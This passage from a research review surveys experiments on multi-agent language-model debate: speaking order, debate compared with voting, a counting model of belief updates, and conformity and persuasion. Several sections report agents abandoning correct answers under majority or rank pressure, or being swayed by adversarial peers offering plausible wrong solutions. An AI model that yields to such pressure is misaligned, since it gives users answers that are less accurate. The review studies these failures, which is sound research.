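Position within a prompt can have a different effect from position in a conversation. *When Order Matters* cites a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents wrote their views independently and only the placement of those views varied. Views placed later had more influence, but in a live debate the first speaker can influence what everyone else writes.

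Studies that find no order effect on accuracy are hard to interpret, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) shuffled the order of its supporting agents for every question. Accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 87.2% in the usual order, and the researchers concluded that order made no real difference to their method. That is enough if only accuracy matters, but showing that both versions got the same questions right would require comparing their answers question by question.

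Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested something closer to the order of charges. Three agents solved puzzles in which each character always lies, always tells the truth or may do either, and they discussed the characters one at a time. In some runs the researchers fixed the order of discussion, and in others the agents agreed on one. Groups with a fixed order identified 3.5 percentage points more of the roles correctly, with a standard error of 1.9 points. This difference isn't statistically significant, but it is consistent with a real effect of several points. Every agent had assigned a role to every character before the discussion began, which may have reduced the influence of the character discussed first.

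Speaking order sometimes matters because agents use what they hear. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) had three agents plan group trips and rotated them through the speaking positions in 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict. When the agents' preferences matched, speaking order made no significant difference. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first, probably because the later speakers, unlike the first, had learned what the others wanted.

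A group can also reach the same outcome in every order because nothing in the discussion affects its decision. Qian didn't vary the speaking order, but the agents in those debates, which included three GPT-5.6 models, changed their initial answers so rarely that a different order could hardly have changed many outcomes.

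## Debate compared with a vote taken before it

When agents answer independently before they debate, researchers can count their answers as votes before and after the debate. Benchmark questions have answer keys, so researchers can also check whether the debate improved on the first vote. Jury researchers have long compared first majorities with verdicts, but they seldom knew which verdict was right.

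A vote taken before debate is hard to beat. Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), this method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points. It works because right answers coincide, while mistakes tend to be spread over many wrong answers.

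### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small open model answer seven sets of questions, with tasks ranging from arithmetic and medicine to judging which of two chatbot replies is better. Agents read all of their peers' replies, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to combine them. Each version ran for two, three or five rounds, which made nine forms of debate. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven sets.

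| Model | One agent | Best of the nine debates | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Picking the best debate after seeing the results favours debate, but the vote still scored higher. With Qwen, debate's whole deficit comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods tie at about 73%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded.

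Debate and the vote scored closer together with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the best debates scored within half a point of the vote on both sets tested. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within a point of the vote on all four sets. Giving the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist put debate 1.8 points ahead of the vote on medical questions, a difference of five questions out of 272.

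The way software extracts the agents' answers can also determine whether debate or the vote scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94% on GSM8K and debate scored 89%. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, debate scored 75% and the vote scored 67%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may therefore have come from answers that the software failed to extract.

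### Why counting replies teaches the agents nothing

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model. Each agent holds some units of belief in each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of its units. After each round, the agent adds one unit to an answer for every reply that chose that answer, including its own.

Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in the right answer and 2 in the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It reads replies from five identical agents, each right with probability 0.6, and adds one unit of belief for each reply. On average three replies are right and two are wrong, so its expected belief in the right answer becomes (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 0.6. Its belief rises to 0.8 if all five replies are right and falls to 0.3 if none are, but the possible changes average to zero when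 weighted by their probabilities.

The expected belief stays the same whatever the numbers. An agent that has *a* of its *n* units on the right answer and reads *m* replies adds, on average, *m* × *a*/*n* units to that answer. Its new expected belief is (*a* + *ma*/*n*) / (*n* + *m*), which simplifies to *a*/*n*. This requires the agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical agents all read one another.

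If there are only two possible answers and each of five agents is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote on their initial replies is right with probability 0.683. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the probability drops to 0.667. Debate doesn't change the agents' average accuracy, but they have all read the same replies, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

This result assumes that agents count replies and ignore the quality of the reasons, so a full derivation and a lucky guess each add one unit. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, and expected belief in every wrong answer stays the same too. These agents don't treat replies as evidence about the truth. An agent that used Bayes' rule and treated the five replies as independent clues, each right 60% of the time, would on average raise its belief in the right answer from 0.6 to about 0.67.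 The theorem therefore describes what happens if models follow the crowd in proportion to its size, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. It was flat on most question sets, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic they averaged 54% in the first round, while a single Qwen agent scored 81%. If that round was the first exchange of answers, reading their peers' answers lowered the agents' accuracy sharply before it levelled off.

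### How one good reply can spread

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* sets out. In their theory, each reply is evidence about a hidden concept that determines the answer. For each possible concept, an agent in effect estimates how likely each reply would be if that concept were the true one, and multiplies these likelihoods. A reply that fits the true concept better than any other, which Hu and colleagues call a correct seed, can then outweigh several that fit it badly. They prove that a correct seed raises expected accuracy in the next round and that, under further conditions, debate then beats the opening vote.

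Suppose an agent answering the cube question gives the right total, 31, a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. It then reads two bare assertions of 18 and one complete factorisation of 1001. Each assertion multiplies the odds by 2/3, and the factorisation multiplies them by 20 because it is twenty times as likely to appear if 31 is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 1.5 × (2/3)² × 20, or about 13, and the probability rises to 0.93. An agent that only counted messages, starting with 3 units for 31 and 2 against, would add one for and two against, ending at 4 each and a probability of 0.5.

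Seungdong Yoa and colleagues argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations. Debate is neutral when identical agents exchange similar replies, but it can correct mistakes when one reply carries much more information than the rest. They conclude that designers should use debate selectively. In the system they built, a lead agent answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. The system used about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent.

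This reconciliation works only if agents can recognise a good reply. A right answer somewhere in the group isn't enough, because in the counting model's worked example, 99% of groups of five contain at least one right reply and expected belief still doesn't rise. If agents couldn't tell a correct derivation from a fluent but wrong one, the wrong one would spread by the same mechanism.

Yoa and colleagues also prove that their system gains at least P × ρ × δ in accuracy. P is how often the leader is unsure, ρ is how often the consulted peers then supply a correct seed, and δ is how much a correct seed helps. With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the gain would be at least three percentage points. But the proof assumes that peers do no harm, on average, when they don't supply a correct seed. Experiments give good reason to doubt that assumption for ordinary debates.

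### What moves debate away from neutral

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. They used the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. In five-round debates where the Qwen agents read all replies, accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. No real system has the key, so they also tested two rules that don't need it. Agents either kept any answer that matched the majority or switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. In two-round debates, both rules reached 76%, which recovered most of what unguided debate had lost but was still slightly below the original vote.

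In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two changes suggested by research on human groups. The first was to start from more varied answers, by sampling ten and choosing five with as many distinct conclusions as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one opening answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

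The second change was to have agents give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, to make the scores track correctness and to teach agents to use one another's scores. In their version of the counting model, a confident reply adds more units than a doubtful one. If confident replies are right more often, expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round instead of staying the same.

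The averages below cover the eight columns of results that Zhu and colleagues report, two of which are subjects within a third.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Vote on first answers | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Debate from varied answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Both changes | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Debate beat the vote by about one point with varied answers alone, and by about two and a half points with confidence training added. The first comparison is somewhat unfair because the varied version drew on ten samples. Confidence training also used answer keys, so the trained models may simply have become better at the questions. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained a version to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. Starting from the same varied answers, it scored 2.0 points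 lower than the confidence version for Qwen and 1.3 points lower for Llama, which is the best estimate of what confidence itself contributed.

The case that diversity breaks the neutrality is weaker. Zhu and colleagues say that diversity improves what a debate starts with but does not change how agents update. Across 26,624 ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety explained less than 1% of the differences in gain. Debate did tend to help more on harder sets of questions, where first answers also varied more.

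Training models for debate itself had a larger effect. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the counting model for an agent's private critique, its own assessment of the replies. In the earlier example, suppose the critique is worth 2 more units. A critique no better than the agent's current belief would put 1.2 of them on the right answer. If it puts 1.6 there, expected belief rises to (3 + 3 + 1.6) / 12, or 0.633. The same advantage adds only 0.021 in the next round, because each agent holds more units by then and new ones change its belief less. Meanwhile the agents grow more alike, which weakens the final vote. This would explain why debates often peak after a round or two.

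Liu and colleagues tried to improve the critique by having a model solve a maths problem several times, then showing it two of its own solutions and rewarding it for a correct final answer. In the more successful version, the pair contained the model's two most common answers in random order, so it couldn't earn the reward by always choosing the first. The table compares models trained this way with models trained only to solve problems alone. Accuracy is averaged over four sets of competition maths problems, with five agents and one round of debate.

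| Model | Trained alone: vote, then debate | Trained for debate: vote, then debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8%, 33.6% | 34.1%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8%, 52.9% | 54.2%, 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2%, 53.6% | 56.7%, 61.6% |

For the largest model, debate went from lowering accuracy by 0.6 points to raising it by 4.9. This is the clearest evidence that debate's neutral effect comes from how models usually respond to one another and that training can change it. It doesn't show whether debate is the best use of the computing power. The debate needed ten answers per problem, five before the exchange and five after. When Liu and colleagues had the debate-trained 8B model answer alone and took a vote over 32 of its answers (four on the largest problem set), average accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate, though a vote over ten answers would have been a fairer comparison.

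### Debates that lower accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed all ten possible groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, allowing repeats. Each group debated for two rounds on samples of 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Debate lowered the accuracy of the vote in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

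The largest loss was 12 points, on MMLU, for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The largest gain was 5.6 points, also on MMLU, for the group with one agent of each kind. Groups with at least two GPT-4o mini agents changed by between −2.2 and +1.0 points. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. The losses were mostly in groups with a majority of weaker models. Three Mistral agents ended at 24.4% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give, so the software may have failed to read some of their answers.

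Wynn and colleagues also report that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The difference between those two counts is the fall in the agents' average accuracy, so it isn't separate evidence of harm. But the switches do show that these debates were not ratifying the agents' first answers. Why agents switched, for example out of deference to a majority, is a separate question from how the overall score changed.

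Besides a vote on first answers, it is useful to compare debate with agents revising alone. An agent in a debate reads its peers' replies and also gets another try at the question, which might help on its own. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these two effects in *The Cost of Consensus*. Teams of ten identical agents answered difficult maths and science questions over three rounds. In one condition, the agents read their peers' reasoning. In the other, called isolated self-correction, they got the same instructions to revise but saw only their own previous answer.

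Debate was never more accurate than self-correction, so for these models, any benefit from a second round did not depend on reading other agents' replies. Debate also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, mostly because each agent had to read up to nine other replies in every round after the first.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the failure to three causes. Agents adopted the most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%, and peers' reasoning unsettled correct answers at rates of up to 70%. The final vote also discarded correct answers that at least one agent had given, leaving the team's accuracy up to 32.3 percentage points below what it would have been if the team had chosen the correct answer whenever a member gave it. On multiple-choice questions, this gap may partly reflect lucky guesses, since ten agents guessing independently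 among four options would produce at least one correct answer 94% of the time, with no way to tell which it was.

The experiment used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and two of the three models answered only 100 questions from each set. Agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, roughly a hundred words, which could cut off an argument before its decisive step. A debate with complete arguments might have done better, but it would have used even more computation.

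### Giving the vote the same budget

Three agents that answer, debate and answer again produce more text than three that vote once. *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a September 2026 study of small models, corrected for this by comparing three agents debating over three rounds with a vote on nine independent answers. Debate scored higher than a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with the nine-answer vote, it had no advantage on GSM8K or MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

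Yet in every condition of *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), persuasion or second thoughts changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which is not what the neutrality theorem predicts. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Most of these corrections came in the first exchange. However, additional independent answers corrected at least as many mistakes for less money.

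A tie between debate and voting is therefore weak evidence that debate only ratifies early verdicts, since accuracy can stay steady while many answers change, as with speaking order. *Statistical Scouting* found that debate among open models beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

The losses also show how much accuracy could improve with a better way of settling disagreements. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies debated questions from six benchmarks, and majority voting was right 74.3% of the time. Choosing the minority's answer whenever the minority was right would have raised this to 84.3%. Some of that ten-point gain is probably unattainable, because a minority can be right by luck.

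### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these results come from models that answer quickly. Models trained to reason at length may be better at checking an argument, or may have less to gain from debate because they have already checked their own answers for mistakes.

Wu and colleagues tested teams of models, including small versions of GPT-5, on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. They varied the size of the team, its mix of models, the order and length of discussion, the visibility of confidence scores and the difficulty of the puzzles. The strength of the individual models and the diversity of the team mattered most. Showing agents one another's confidence brought only limited gains, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where training had first made the scores meaningful. Majority pressure discouraged agents from correcting mistakes independently, but effective teams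 overturned wrong majorities. Improvement was most closely associated with logically valid reasoning, which fits the theory of Hu and colleagues better than a model of agents that only count votes. However, a stronger model, such as the full GPT-5, broke ties, so some final answers may owe more to it than to the debate.

The largest gains come from two mid-sized reasoning models. Vamosi and Forkert, in *CRAwDAD* (2026), had Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 discuss 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, the first could defend or revise its answer, and the second had the last word. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4%, and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%. The gains were larger on counterfactual questions, such as whether a student who drank coffee would have scored lower without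 it, with Qwen3 rising from 71.5% to 80.4%.

Deferring to Qwen3, the stronger model, would have produced 84.2% accuracy. The final accuracy was five points higher, which means that the weaker model's objections often led to a better answer. The debates also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% stated confidence. But Vamosi and Forkert compared the final answers only with those given before debate. A vote can't settle a yes-or-no question on which two agents disagree, and the study didn't test a vote over several answers from Qwen3, or Qwen3 revising its own work. Either might have produced part of the gain.

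None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Qian's debates included GPT-5.6 models, but they used survey questions with no right answer, so they can't show whether discussion improved accuracy. A useful test would give current reasoning models equal budgets for debate, independent answers and private revision. It would also need questions harder than those in the usual benchmarks, so that the first answers contain errors to correct.

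Much of the work people now give such models has no short answer to vote on. Choi and colleagues tested one such task, summarising 30 news articles, and found that three rounds of debate barely changed how closely the best summary matched the reference text. But matching words is a crude measure of a summary, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters is a poor guide to how a much stronger model would use another model's criticism. First drafts of a research plan or a long proof all differ, so a majority vote isn't possible, and debate would instead have to do better than models revising their own drafts alone.

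## Conformity, persuasion and attachment to one's own answer

Four things can influence an agent's answer during a debate: chance, the number of peers who disagree, the reasons they give, and the agent's own earlier answer. Researchers can estimate how strong each influence is by varying what the agent sees before it answers again.

### Changes with no peers in sight

The experiment that Hao and colleagues used to define strict conformity also shows how much several of these influences contribute. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and the experiment's 5,200 cases come from the questions on which they disagreed, about a fifth of the total.

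Agents that reconsidered alone changed their answer in 37% of cases. The share rose to 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and to 51% when they also saw the reasoning. More than half of the changes made after seeing peers' answers came from agents that also changed when alone, though not always to the same answer. An ordinary debate doesn't test agents alone, so an observer would attribute all of these changes to the peers. The rates are high partly because copies of the model had already disagreed on these questions, so its answers were unstable before the agents reconsidered.

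Reconsidering alone still helped. It corrected 727 wrong answers, made 452 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another 744 times. Bertalanič and Fortuna found something similar in their small models, where every multi-round procedure, including a noise control, was substantially more accurate than a single first answer.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed only 48%. Peers' answers may steady a model that tends to change its answer when asked to reconsider, so the difference between the rates with and without them can't always measure social pressure.

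### The weight of numbers

In 3,277 of the GPT-4o cases, the agent kept its answer when alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answer letters, without their reasons. Of these switches, 36% corrected a mistake, slightly more than the 31% that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The remaining 33% exchanged one wrong answer for another.

It would have helped more if more agents had had peers with the right answer. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that had the same number of peers agreeing with them. The table gives the rates when agents saw only letters. The last column covers only agents that had at least one peer with the right answer.

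| Peers, out of four, who shared the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 22% | 34% |
| 3 | 6% | 19% |

The number of allies clearly matters, since an agent with none was many times more likely to give in than one with three. But it doesn't explain the bottom row, where a single dissenting peer won over 19% of agents when the dissenter was right and 6% when the dissenter was wrong, although the agents saw only answer letters. Seeing another answer may lead the model to check it, and right answers pass that check more often. Or the wrong agents may have been less confident from the start. Averaged over equal levels of support, agents adopted right answers 33% of the time and wrong ones 24%.

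To control the peers' answers, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that were wrong and had kept their answer when alone, and made up the answer letters of their four peers. With no right answer among the four, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. The figure was 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An agent that always took the most common letter would score 0%, 0%, about 50% and 100%, so GPT-4o's results were not far from those of counting votes. The clearest departure from vote counting is the rise from 5.6% to 14.0%, because three peers gave the same wrong answer in both conditions and only the fourth peer's answer changed.

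Other evidence suggests that peers do more harm than good. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six invented peers, in phrases such as "I go with (B)". In the baseline, where three peers gave the right answer and the other three gave different wrong ones, models abandoned a right answer 15.6% of the time. This rose to 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. When all six gave the right answer, the share of mistakes that models corrected rose by much less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

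That comparison is uneven because the right answer already had three votes in the baseline and no wrong answer had more than one. Switching to six wrong votes is therefore a bigger change than switching to six right ones. Without the baseline, the figures are 62.9% and 51.5%. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that an answer letter alone gives little help in solving them.

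The average also covers models that behave quite differently. When all six peers disagreed with it, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a right answer 95.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 98.2% of the time, so it was about as easy to correct as to mislead. Gemma-2-9B gave up a right answer 18.4% of the time and corrected a wrong one 5.0% of the time.

Neither model is obviously unreasonable. Suppose a question has four options, each peer is right 60% of the time, and the peers' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A peer then names the right answer with probability 0.6 and each wrong one with probability 0.133, so a vote for an answer multiplies its odds against any other by 4.5. Six matching votes multiply the odds by 4.5⁶, or more than 8,000, which should make even a very confident agent switch. If the six peers are copies that share every mistake, they count as one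 vote and multiply the odds by only 4.5. Qwen's answers fit independent peers, while Gemma's fit peers whose opinions are worth almost nothing. The prompts gave no information about the peers' reliability, so the models had no basis for judging which assumption was closer to the truth.

A peer's rank is harder to defend as evidence that its answer is right. Calling one of the peers in the mixed group a "team leader" or "research director" raised the share of right answers abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered the share of mistakes corrected.

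### What reasons add to a vote

Showing agents their peers' reasoning improved their decisions only slightly more than showing them the answer letters, a smaller gain than would be expected if agents weighed arguments well. On the disputed questions, the average GPT-4o agent was right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone, 44.5% after seeing the letters and 45.9% after reading the reasoning as well. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read their peers' full reasoning. Reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers but made 107 correct ones wrong, and it took 57% more tokens.

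Reasoning mostly strengthened the majority. Right agents with no allies gave in 96% of the time when their opponents supplied reasons, up from 68% when they supplied only answer letters. When a wrong agent had three allies and faced one right peer, the peer won it over 15% of the time with reasoning and 19% without it. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the peer's argument helped. The three arguments for the agent's own side may have cancelled it out.

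A peer's conclusion alone can strongly affect an agent's answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed only the conclusion of a message passed from one agent to another. On three question-answering benchmarks, correcting a wrong conclusion raised the second agent's accuracy by 23 to 46 percentage points, while making a correct one wrong lowered it by 36 to 72 points. An agent that checked each conclusion against the evidence would have been much less affected.

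Some evidence also suggests that agents respond to the quality of arguments. Wu and colleagues had a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, grade the arguments in their logic-puzzle debates from 1 to 4, and checked whether agents followed the ones with high grades. Weaker models judged their peers' arguments poorly, which made them behave less rationally in debate. In *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), valid criticism rarely led to a wrong answer, while invalid criticism led to right and wrong answers about equally often. But the sample was small, and the relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers started from right and wrong outcomes and looked back at the criticism that preceded them.

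An agent's explanation of why it changed its answer is poor evidence of the actual cause. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), experimenters cut off agents' written reasoning at different points and checked which answer each agent was about to give. After a peer's message, they could sometimes detect a new answer before the agent had written anything. The written reasoning can't have caused those changes, though the peer's argument may have, because a model processes the whole message before it starts to write.

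### Changes between two wrong answers

A third of the conforming GPT-4o agents moved from one wrong answer to another. Multiple-choice scoring registers no progress in these cases, even if the new answer is nearer the truth. *Beyond Correctness*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles whose answers are coloured grids. A grid with two wrong squares is closer to the solution than one with twenty, so the researchers could measure how far each revision moved.

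Agents were more likely to revise when their grids were further from the solution. Revisions of wrong grids also tended to move towards the solution, even when the final grid was still wrong. A debate can therefore improve answers without raising accuracy. The improvement need not come from persuasion, however, because a grid with twenty wrong squares has a lot of room to improve, and an agent might also get closer by trying again alone.

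Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when a peer's grid was nearly right. This makes sense if agents check their peers' answers, because a nearly right answer passes most checks. It is a bad sign for debates among strong models, whose mistakes are often small and in otherwise sound work.

### Bad arguments that persuade

Responding to the content of an argument is good only if the agent can tell good arguments from bad ones. Hao and colleagues tested this with a single invented peer that always defended a wrong answer. The prompt presented a right answer as the model's own earlier choice. The peer then gave the wrong answer alone, or with a claim that it was correct, generic text that didn't help solve the question, or a plausible but mistaken solution written by GPT-5.4. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer across the 500 cases.

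| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a solution that addressed the question. Empty text seems to have made GPT-4o more willing to agree, but DeepSeek adopted the answer about half as often after empty text as after a bare claim, perhaps because the lack of a real argument made the peer less convincing. In a second version of the experiment, generic text had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so its reaction may depend on the wording.

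The percentages would be much lower in an ordinary debate. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o agents had already shown signs of being talked out of right answers, and in about half the cases the right answer in the prompt had not come from the agent itself. The mistaken solutions were also about a hundred tokens longer than the generic text, and some of their effect may have come from that extra length.

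Longer arguments do seem to be more persuasive. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an agent deciding for a group became less accurate as its adversarial peers grew more numerous, more capable or more long-winded. Appeals to credibility or logic could sway it further, depending on the context. Being swayed by length isn't always irrational, since a longer argument may contain more substance, but these peers were arguing for wrong answers, so any extra substance made the agent's decisions worse.

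An agent that adopts a wrong answer because of a plausible but false derivation has still changed its mind, like Ellsworth's jurors who accepted a false account of self-defence. Debate can therefore change minds through argument without making a group more accurate.

### Telling agents to hold firm

Hao and colleagues tested whether prompting agents to be more independent would help. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available before the exchange, and gave the prompt to the 20% most likely to do so. Harmful changes in this group fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to pick out agents that were already right and at high risk of giving in, but the agents that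 are right can't be identified without the key.

Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the number of agents that switched from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases the number rose. Qu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, which protected right answers only when every peer was wrong. Adding a final round of reflection made models less likely to change their answers, including wrong ones.

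### The pull of an agent's own answer

So far the agents seem too easily led, yet in some debates they hardly changed their votes. Part of the explanation is that an agent in a debate usually sees its own earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of seeing that answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a preprint later published in Nature Machine Intelligence.

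In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose the latitude of a city from two options. A second prompt then either repeated the model's answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They tested 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions. This design wouldn't work with people, because they would remember their first answer even when it was hidden.

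The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the adviser gave no answer, the model never changed a visible answer and, judging from the averages, changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. Seeing its own choice also raised the model's confidence in that choice by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the choice contained no new information about the city.

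Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the model's bias toward its own visible answer. On an easy task with a wrong answer planted as its own, the model changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what the prompt showed. The bias was about as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it didn't arise merely because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training.

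The most telling test changed only who had supposedly given the first answer. When the prompt attributed that answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2% of the time) as when it was hidden (31.3%). Gemma therefore favours an answer because the answer is its own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones.

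### Stubborn and suggestible at once

The same model gave far too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how much its confidence should change, given its starting confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. When the model couldn't see its own answer, its confidence fell 2.58 times as much as it should have after the adviser disagreed, but rose only 1.1 times as much as it should have after the adviser agreed.

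The model's clearest error was in how it responded to an adviser with 50% accuracy. On a question with two options, such advice is no better than chance, so the model should have ignored it. Yet it switched answers more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 0.77. With a 70% accurate adviser, that threshold rose to 0.96, although a Bayesian would switch only below 0.70.

These two biases push in opposite directions, and the same model can look both stubborn and suggestible. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer.

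The model's confidence should fall by 0.17. If its answer is hidden, its confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to about 0.37, so it switches answers. If its answer is visible, it still overreacts to the disagreement, by a factor of about 2.0, which alone would lower its confidence to about 0.46. But seeing its own answer adds back 0.21, so its confidence ends at about 0.67 and it keeps its answer. These factors are averages over many questions, so individual cases will differ.

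When the model's earlier answer is visible, it ends close to the Bayesian answer because the errors in its two steps offset each other. An experimenter who saw only that result would think the model had weighed the advice sensibly. Across all the questions where the adviser disagreed, the model was underconfident by 0.30 when its earlier answer was hidden and overconfident by only 0.09 when it was visible. A format change that removes one bias, such as hiding agents' earlier answers, could therefore make their decisions worse because nothing would offset the other bias.

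Kumaran and colleagues suspect that models are oversensitive to criticism because training on human ratings rewards them for deferring to people. But simple deference should also make models overreact to agreement, and they didn't. The researchers explain the models' attachment to their own visible answers as a drive to stay consistent, which psychologists also find in people who have just made a choice.

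This account fits the turn-taking experiments, where GPT-4.1 readily followed Claude when GPT-4.1 spoke second but resisted once it had given its own verdict. It also fits Ersoz's jurors, who could see their own speeches throughout. The latitude test differs from real debates in important ways, though, because the adviser gave no reasons and most of the models answered without reasoning first. Nobody has yet shown that the same two forces act in the same proportions in current models that think at length before replying.

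### Confidence that passes every starting point

If agents only defended their first answers or moved towards one another, a group's beliefs would stay within their initial range. Three agents that give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 might settle anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, but not at 0.9. Standard models of how opinions spread have this property, including one in which everyone remains partly attached to their initial view.

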